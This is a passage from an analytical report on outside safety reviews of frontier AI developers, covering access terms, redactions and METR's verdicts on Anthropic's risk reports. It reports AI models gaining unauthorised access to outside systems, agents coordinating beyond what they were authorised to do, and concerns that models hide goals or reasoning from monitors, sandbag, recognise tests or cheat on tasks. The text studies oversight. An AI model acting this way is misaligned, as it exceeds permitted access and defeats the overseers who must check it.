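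This makes mandatory publication unnecessary only if readers know that the developer has a review to publish. In the running example, suppose the developer commissions one review and hides it if the reviewer objects. If everyone knows that the review took place, silence proves that the system is unsafe, because a safe one would have passed. If developers commission reviews for only half of all systems, regardless of whether they are safe, silence raises the probability that a system is unsafe only from 10% to about 15%. If they do so for one system in ten, the probability rises only to 10.6%, so a developer can hide a bad review with little loss of confidence in its system.

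The argument also fails if there are plausible innocent reasons for silence, such as trade secrets or security. In a Future of Life Institute survey of AI companies (2025), one developer said it used outside organisations for evaluation but preferred not to name them. It may well have had a good reason, but readers who don't know which organisations took part can't ask them whether they objected, or notice if one is missing next year.

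Announcing a review before it starts makes a missing report more informative, because readers will notice if it never appears, even if the developer has the right to block it. Readers still need to know what else the developer can remove or refuse to show, which depends on the terms of each review.

### What companies could withhold from the Frontier Risk Report

METR was unusually open about the terms behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. It assessed whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the unedited text of their reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR then wrote a private report for each company.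 METR also wrote the public report, but the companies decided which non-public facts it could disclose.

The companies had no right to approve that report. METR sent them a draft as notice a week before publication and made minor edits in response. METR considers this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit some of its reports to companies for approval.

Any company could leave METR's project, for any reason, before approving the release of its non-public information, and METR would not announce that it had left. This does little to weaken METR's findings about the companies that stayed, but readers may take those companies to represent the whole industry. If a fifth company had started, turned out to have poor monitoring and left, the published report would have covered only the remaining four, and readers would have had no way to tell. The option to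 leave can also affect a review even if no company uses it, because the reviewer knows that a harsh approach might end the project.

METR acknowledges this pressure. Its need for good relationships with the companies was one reason it offered the silent exit, and also made it slower to contest redactions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions despite this, and a careful reviewer might have dropped the weak claims anyway. But readers would want to know whether one company's risk was much greater than another's, and the lack of comparisons leaves that out.

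Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR included a statement that, except where the report noted otherwise, nothing it had redacted was important to its conclusions. It noted a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant, which it calls a subjective judgement. Several interesting details that supported its main claims were redacted without a note. One of those claims was that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, so the missing details may have made the danger seem less concrete. Readers still learn much more from the statement than they would from unexplained redactions, because somebody who saw the missing text has vouched that it didn't change the result.

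Readers can't assume that METR can always publish without the developer's approval. In May 2026, it could publish the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, without OpenAI's approval. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. METR disclosed at the top of the post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve it because METR had received sensitive information.

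### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack became public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations that will work inside it:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months. They will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
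- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It may set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a study of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow this with about eight more weeks and broader access in early 2027.
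- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training and help to correct unwanted behaviour. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish some findings.

Each of the four assessors has a different question to answer, so approval from all four would not count as four votes for one safety claim, and the jury calculations for a panel of four don't apply. The blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise. He compares Goodfire's role to contract work and points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A developer that sets the questions can leave a gap like this even if every assessor is excellent.

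Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the outside team and can choose which employees they speak to. Mother Jones discloses a conflict of interest, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but other accounts also describe restrictions on contact with staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list approaches the Apollo team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

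Letting the company choose whom an assessor interviews could matter a lot. Suppose two of the 50 employees who work on a model know about a serious problem. An assessor who interviews ten of the 50 at random has about a 36% chance of meeting at least one of them. If the company picks the ten and leaves both out, the chance is zero, even if everyone she meets is honest. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complains in the same article that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might have learned what employees were worried about without interviewing anyone.

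Apollo's publication terms are better. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how each removal affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. It will also list the questions it could not answer.

Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless it establishes the facts independently or OpenAI formally confirms them. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to say so. Grossman and Milgrom's argument then applies, because the public will know that there was something to confirm. How much this should worry the public depends on how much Apollo can reveal about the subject. "OpenAI declined to confirm one statement about monitoring" would be much more worrying than a refusal with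 no context.

Transluce's terms seem less favourable to readers. According to thezvi, Transluce can't share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are often the newest. Because the terms keep those results out of the report whatever Transluce finds, readers can't treat their absence as a sign of a problem.

### Did OpenAI break its promise?

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October think the agreements give auditors less access than Altman promised. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that in his last week at the company he saw outside auditors bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and he says nobody had a good answer. Balesni is in a dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support his main point, since most employees can use Slack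 and don't need permission to talk to a colleague.

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's work will be narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. It says its rules are meant to balance deep access against security, confidentiality, oversight and the independence of the assessments. The company told NPR, in a statement carried by Boise State Public Radio, that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI also says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a way to get company statements about things they have learned informally.

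The point about standards is only partly convincing. No binding standard exists, but OpenAI had detailed proposals to work from. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September with more than 100 signatories, asked for access equivalent to that of a company's highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff. It also asked for full editorial control, protection from retaliation, and redactions that expire. In May, OpenAI had published its own advice on outside evaluations, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which it hoped would inform emerging standards.

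Security and confidentiality are better reasons for limiting access. An assessor with full access to Slack could read about unreleased products and commercial plans unrelated to safety, and might later work for a competitor. But at least one rival has accepted the same risk, which makes these reasons less persuasive.

Transluce's chief executive and its head of governance signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted terms well short of what the letter asked for. That was probably still the right decision, since refusing would have left the public with no outside report on those tests. But it illustrates what NPR calls a lopsided power dynamic between evaluators and AI companies.

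### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic has come closer to employee-like access, with an arrangement very different from an approved list. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that on 15 October 2026 the company announced it had given six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on AI alignment.

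Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can dispute those redactions publicly without revealing what they cover. Anthropic seems to have softened its position to reach these terms. Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

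METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Narrowly defined investigations | Anthropic must approve |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, and the evaluator can dispute redactions publicly |
| Highest (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It is in the lowest tier, so Anthropic could block an unfavourable review. But Anthropic has announced the review, so people will notice if nothing appears, and SecureBio has already published a pilot review of the previous report. A favourable SecureBio review deserves less credit than a METR report of the same quality, mainly because readers can't tell what Anthropic would have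 refused to approve.

Some critics doubt that even the highest tier is enough. Evelyn Aswad, a professor of international law at the University of Oklahoma, asks in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Her question applies to the design of the whole arrangement, not just the size of METR's team. Experts also told Reuters that they were concerned about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

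Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The access is similar, but the appointment is not. The regulator chooses a bank's inspectors, and a bank that dislikes their findings can't replace them. Anthropic chose METR and created the tiers itself. It would probably damage its reputation if it sent METR away after a critical report, but that risk protects METR less than a legal right to stay would.

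### What the law requires

Recent rules have done more to encourage outside reviews than to stop developers from choosing their reviewers. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ AI evaluators, and another that creates a registry of evaluators. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state legislator who supported both laws, is concerned that evaluators can have a conflict of interest because they sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026).

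Standards and a registry could exclude incompetent reviewers, but they may not stop a developer from choosing the most lenient qualified one. In the earlier example, the strict and lenient reviewers could both be on the registry. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether California should require developers of the most powerful systems to accept embedded evaluators, and whether the state should define an adequate audit.

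The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers that sign it to use independent external evaluators for models that pose systemic risk. The developers appoint the evaluators, and can go without them in some cases, such as when they search early but fail to find anyone qualified.

In the White House agreement of September 2026, six companies voluntarily pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI says its new agreements with four firms support its commitments under the White House agreement, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If so, a company can satisfy the pledge with assessors it chose itself, on terms it negotiated with each.

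### How to make a favourable verdict informative again

Publishing the terms in advance addresses the problem shown by the calculation at the start of this section. If a developer names each reviewer, the question and the expected date before the work begins, readers can count the reports that are never published. They could then tell an approval by the only reviewer asked from an approval by one of three reviewers whose other two reports are missing. The announcement also has to identify the version of the system, or the developer could quietly switch to a version that passes.

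Reviewers also need the right to publish unfavourable findings without the developer's permission, and to keep that right if the developer ends the review early. Otherwise a developer can cancel a review that is going badly before the report is written. The Frontier Risk Report lacked this protection because companies could leave without any public notice. A weaker version, which would burden developers very little, would let the reviewer announce that a company had left and whether it gave a reason.

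Some redactions are unavoidable, so readers need to know whether they mattered. The reviewer should tell them, since the developer has a reason to call every redaction trivial. It helps if she describes the type of information removed and says whether seeing it would make a reader more or less worried. The AI Evaluator Forum's proposal for time limits on redactions would add a check on her judgement, because people could eventually read the missing passages.

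A statement about redactions covers only what the reviewer saw and the public did not, so it leaves out any test result that the developer never showed her. A reviewer should therefore also list what she asked for and did not get, as Apollo plans to do for the questions it can't assess. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's argument about automated research, METR (2026) disclosed that it had received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, and it tried to mark each place where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence. Readers can therefore see which conclusions depend on evidence they can't check.

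None of these measures stops a developer from inviting only lenient reviewers. To prevent that, someone else has to choose the reviewers, as in the Gujarat experiment, where researchers randomly assigned pollution auditors to plants. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for several meaningfully independent evaluators, but not for an outside body to choose them. In the example with strict and lenient reviewers, random assignment would lower the probability that an approved system is unsafe from 6.3% to 4.3%. It would also give reviewers less reason to please the developer, because a favourable report would no longer help them get the next job.

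Having an outside body appoint the reviewer also has drawbacks. A public body might choose badly, since few people understand frontier AI systems well enough to judge the candidates, and some of those people have close ties to the companies. Developers also have legitimate reasons to refuse some reviewers, such as those about to join a competitor. The public body could let a developer reject a proposed reviewer for a stated reason, and publish how often it does so. A developer that rejected four reviewers before accepting a fifth would then have to explain why.

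## What have reviews of AI systems found, and how have their verdicts held up?

METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, and each time it agreed with the company about the level of risk. This could be because the models posed little danger or because METR rarely disagrees. The details help distinguish these explanations. METR rejected much of Anthropic's reasoning while accepting its conclusions, and Anthropic later discovered things that neither it nor METR had known.

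### The October 2025 reviews

Anthropic wrote its first report to practise making an argument that its safety policy would eventually require, and having others review it. The argument would have to explain how the company had reduced the dangers from models with misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Bowman and colleagues called the document a risk report instead of a safety case because they were estimating the existing risk, not arguing that it met a level fixed in advance.

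METR began its official review on 20 August 2025. A small team received both the full report and the version Anthropic planned to publish, as well as a draft of the internal review by Ziegler and Hubinger. The team also saw sample data from earlier alignment tests and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below one of its thresholds for dangerous autonomy. Anthropic let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

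METR then asked Anthropic to confirm what METR calls an assurance checklist, ten assumptions that outsiders can't easily test. Among them were that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability, that nobody had seen it deliberately underperform at any point in training, and that researchers had told METR everything essential they knew about its dangerous abilities. Anthropic answered, but METR could not publish the answers.

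To check for misrepresentation, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers. Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal Slack, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. METR interviewed only one person before finishing the review, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check. If one in five of the relevant employees knew that an answer was wrong, interviewing one of them at random would miss the problem 80% of the time.

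The checklist still led to an important correction. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and reviewers read this text for signs of bad intentions. If a developer penalises a model for writing down such intentions, the model may learn to keep them out of the text without giving them up. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

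The correction weakened one of the report's three general claims, that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR "mostly" agreed with this claim and with a second, that the model was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. It agreed fully only with the third, that the model was unreliable at complex tasks.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published one lists 9 and 3. It would be wrong to conclude that Anthropic repaired half of the flaws in its argument. Some of the remaining issues were new, and Anthropic had dealt with some of the old ones by explaining things to METR privately. The three significant issues in the final version were:

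- The model might hide misaligned goals without ever reasoning about them in writing.
- It might recognise tests in the same unspoken way, which would make Anthropic's alignment tests less informative.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging its safety research or corrupting its training data. METR thought current models might manage this if the company took no precautions.

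METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, so Anthropic checked the review before publication. METR understood informally that the check was meant to protect confidential information, not to approve its conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes. METR also thought the redactions in Anthropic's own report were reasonable. But METR relied on redacted information when it agreed that the verdict covered Opus 4.1 as well as Opus 4, so readers can't check that part themselves.

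### What insiders and outsiders each caught

The internal reviewers also endorsed the risk level while doubting some of the arguments and evidence. Bowman and colleagues say that working with the two review teams led them to substantially revise their account of the possible dangers and supported changes to how Anthropic trains its models. They do not say which team prompted which change. METR had also read the internal draft, so it may have left out a point only because the internal reviewers had already raised it. The public record therefore does not identify a flaw that the internal review caught and METR would have missed.

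There is better evidence in the other direction. Anthropic's staff could have investigated the training pressure at any time, but the wrong answer stood until an outsider asked for details. METR did not have the company's training records, though, so it could not have found the error without the staff's help. Similarly, in August 2026, Anthropic discovered a break-in by one of its models while collecting files for METR.

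Outsiders have also found weaknesses by attacking a developer's safeguards directly. METR's *Updates* page records that in March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. Both companies had therefore missed flaws that a skilled attacker could find in less than a month. The companies' own employees might have done just as well with the same task and time, so the testers may not have succeeded because they were outsiders.

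Internal reviewers have the advantage when a review depends on records that the developer will not release. In 2025, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more computation it had used to train Opus 4 than for earlier models. An internal reviewer could probably have checked the figure. Internal reviews are therefore most useful for establishing facts, if someone asks the right questions and the reviewers are free to report the answers.

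### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. One of the company's four general claims this time was that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives this claim the verdict "Uncertain".

That doubt also affects Anthropic's claim, which METR accepted, that its tests had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals. This finding provides little reassurance if the model could have hidden such goals.

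METR had two major disagreements with the report on Opus 4.6. It thought the evidence about the model's goals was weak because many of the tests were artificial, Anthropic had not analysed in depth whether the model recognised them, and the model still sometimes cheated on tasks. It also thought Anthropic had little evidence of any upper limit on what the model could do without human help. The main evidence was a small survey of employees. In 2025, METR had accepted the claim about the earlier model's lack of ability more readily than any other, so the new report lacked much of the evidence that had best supported the previous one.

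Private correspondence with Anthropic resolved some of METR's objections and raised new doubts. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that rewarded power-seeking. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but that people had done a basic check of those. METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed that a test of covert sabotage had problems with its method, and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at sabotage than the published score implied. METR became slightly less worried about the model's performance on that test, but more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Anthropic's report included none of this correspondence.

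METR reviewed the original report of 11 February and a corrected version of 3 March separately, and recommends that readers use the first review. In 2025, METR published only its verdict on the corrected text and gave the earlier count of issues in a footnote. The new practice is better because a review of the original shows how good a developer's argument is before outsiders have helped to fix it, which readers need to know when they judge a report that no outsider has reviewed.

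METR was much harsher in its May 2026 review of Anthropic's argument about automated research, and accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence. The argument relied on another employee survey, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of them. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR had found in earlier research that people answering such surveys often misjudge how much AI helps them.

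METR also pointed out that the argument left out the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. Six months later, this possibility became the main subject of METR's next review of the topic.

### From "very low" to "low"

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report covering its models up to 15 July. It raised its rating for the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The new rating also covers later models, so the change doesn't show that the earlier rating was wrong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations two that METR had raised in March: models may have stronger covert abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

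The verdict in the section on known chemical and biological weapons more clearly failed to hold up. Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, had a gap that no one noticed for eleven months, and ai.rud.is notes that the company revised its earlier assessment for the worse. The safety argument had relied on a safeguard that was not fully working, which is very hard to discover by reading the argument.

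Anthropic published the August report without an external review. thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a trust in the company's governance structure had the power to request one but had not. METR's review of the misalignment section appeared more than two months later, on 20 October.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say their review was "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's method but affirmed that the risk was low. Reviewers who see only the developer's report can find gaps in its reasoning but will seldom discover that a factual statement is false. In 2025, for example,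 METR learned about the training pressure only by asking for information that was not in the report.

METR had far more access for the section on automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought these models had plausibly already crossed the threshold Anthropic set as an early warning.

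| METR's review | Subject | Anthropic's conclusion | Anthropic's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed | Mostly adequate, with three significant issues |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Agreed | Two major disagreements, and unsure about one of four general claims |
| May 2026 | Automated research with Opus 4.6 | Agreed, because of other evidence | Inadequate |
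| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment in models up to July 2026 | Agreed | Questioned the method |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated research with models up to July 2026 | Agreed that the risk was low | Thought the models had plausibly crossed the warning threshold |

Anthropic has a perfect record in the third column, but the fourth column is a better guide to its next report because it shows how well the company reasons about evidence before the outcome is known. The five agreements are far from five independent confirmations, since they come from one organisation that relied heavily on the developer's evidence.

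### What the 2026 break-ins show about earlier verdicts

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. It had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. The search missed some transcripts, and in August, while assembling material for METR, the company found a fourth incident, which had happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes all four. In each, the company had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet.

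The incidents do not refute METR's verdicts, because the verdicts concerned catastrophes and nothing close to a catastrophe happened. But one year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence that the risk was "very low". Suppose one person puts the risk of catastrophe at one in 1,000 per year and another puts it at one in 20. The first would give a year without a catastrophe a probability of 99.9% and the second 95%, so such a year favours the first estimate by a ratio of only 1.05. It would take about 46 such years to favour it by ten to one.

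The break-ins tell us more about the evidence behind the verdicts. METR's confidence about Opus 4.6 in March rested partly on the model's uneventful weeks in public use. That statement about public use was still correct, because the January break-in happened in a test of an early version. But neither METR nor Anthropic knew at the time that a version of the model had already broken into a real organisation's system. In October 2025 METR had recommended that Anthropic work harder to collect and document incidents, so that a claim to have found nothing worrying would be more convincing. The fourth incident supports that recommendation, because it went undiscovered for seven months.

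How much the break-ins should lower a reader's confidence in the safety claim depends on how much more likely they would be if the claim were false. If they would be twice as likely, a reader who gave the claim a 5% chance of being false should raise that to about 9.5%. A factor of two may be too high, because a well-intentioned model that believed it was in a simulation might have done the same thing. Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. According to criticism that thezvi reports, Anthropic later walked this statement back.

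The incidents count against Anthropic's safeguards whatever the models' goals were, because the set-up failed to isolate the models and nobody noticed for months. Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 had relied partly on security and monitoring to stop a model from taking ambitious harmful actions. METR agreed with Anthropic's claim in March, though with significant reservations about the reasoning. Anthropic and METR should now both be somewhat less confident in that claim.

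After the fourth discovery, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then examined the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, and it is also a small test of the method, similar to checking whether a review finds planted flaws. But a method that catches 47% of incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. The four were also alike, since all came from tests built by the same partner, so the search may be worse at finding other kinds of incidents.

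Two months before OpenAI's July incident, METR warned in its Frontier Risk Report that small rogue deployments were plausible. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in that incident do not quite fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment, because they were taking part in an authorised test, but they coordinated without permission on a scale that OpenAI had not intended. The warning, which came from an assessment METR designed itself, has therefore held up fairly well.

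### How fast is Anthropic's research speeding up?

If AI speeds up the development of AI, dangerous abilities may arrive before developers have safeguards for them. Anthropic and METR have both published figures on this, but the figures measure different things.

| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Speed of its AI research, compared with the same research without AI | Significantly faster, but not believed to be twice as fast |
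| Anthropic, September 2026 | Share of AI development tasks that Claude "leads" | 26% |
| METR, November 2026 | Growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with earlier growth | 1.9 times |
| METR, November 2026 | Improvement on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 |
| Anthropic staff, October 2026 | Their own productivity, compared with working without AI | About 12 times |

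The August statement comes from Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), and thezvi mentions the September figure. That figure is the share of work Claude leads, not how fast the work gets done. Suppose all tasks are the same size and people used to do them one after another. If Claude now finished its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work would take 74% of the time, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. The real speed-up could be higher, because Claude also helps with tasks that people lead, or lower, because people have to check its work.

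In September, Anthropic also estimated the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Its main estimate is that this number rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

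METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the 1.9-fold acceleration, and other changes for the rest. On that guess, the pace would have risen from 1 to about 1.18 without AI, so AI would be making research about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The same calculation with METR's upper figure of 3 gives about 2.1. The calculation is rough, and it understates AI's contribution if research was getting harder and would have slowed down without AI.

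METR's headline figure is therefore compatible with Anthropic's August statement that AI had not doubled the speed of its research. METR's estimate is also for October, and it uses models that Anthropic finished training after the August report. METR still judged that the August report understated the acceleration at the time.

The staff's estimate of 12 deserves the least weight because it came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered it very weak evidence. Even a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

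METR's investigation was much deeper than its 2025 review. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, compared with one in 2025. They saw test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and internal forecasts. Two Anthropic researchers spent substantial time collecting and analysing data for them, so METR's evidence was not entirely independent of the company. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the investigation seems to have changed their minds.

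Readers can check very little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages and says the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. In the Frontier Risk Report, by contrast, METR had said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted.

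Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster and increase the danger. This is a reasonable concern, though withholding the causes also protects Anthropic's commercial interests, as he acknowledged.

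The redactions matter more because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR also changed its mind several times about what might slow progress down. Another expert with the same evidence might therefore have reached a different conclusion, but outsiders cannot check this from the published version. The estimate of "around twice" is best treated as the opinion of one well-informed and candid reviewer, and its range of 1.3 to 3 is worth taking seriously.

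A few days later Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and decided that the model did not cross the company's threshold for automated research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi argues that Anthropic could not say this with confidence after METR's report. He concedes that METR's estimate was for a newer internal model, but he thinks the two are reasonably close in ability. Anthropic may have been right about Mythos 5.2, but this shows that a developer can still make the final decision itself after an unwelcome finding from a reviewer with exceptional access.

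### Do developers act on what reviewers find?

A review makes a system safer only if the developer acts on the problems it reveals. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, looks for public evidence that developers do this. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluations of frontier AI by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 separate findings.

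They then kept 211 findings that were unfavourable, came from tests or observations, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might amount to a credible hazard under developers' own safety policies. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. For 154 of those (86%), they found no "specific and proportionate" public response from the company.

A response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company publicly documented it and explicitly credited the finding. A general statement that the company takes safety seriously would not count, nor would a complete fix that the company never mentioned.

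The 86% is therefore the share of significant findings with no documented response, not the share that companies ignored. A developer might fix a weakness quietly to avoid attracting attackers, or fix it without naming the people who found it. The 25 documented responses make up 14% of the significant findings. If companies publicly credit half of the repairs that outside findings prompt, they acted on about 28% of the findings; if they credit one in five, they acted on about 70%. The study cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

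In 2025 Anthropic dealt with some of METR's objections before either document was public, and in 2026 it resolved others in private correspondence. Readers know about these responses only because METR chose to describe them. Companies may also have ignored some private findings, and a study of published evaluations would miss those too.

Governments also have a weak public record of acting on these findings. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings in some way, but had taken binding action on only one. The researchers compare AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for responding to a finding, fixing the problem and checking the fix.

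Reviewers often approve a system while recommending improvements, as METR did in 2025 when it advised Anthropic to test its monitoring against models with known bad behaviours. If the developer later says nothing about a recommendation, someone reading the favourable verdict doesn't know whether the developer followed it, and should not assume that it did.
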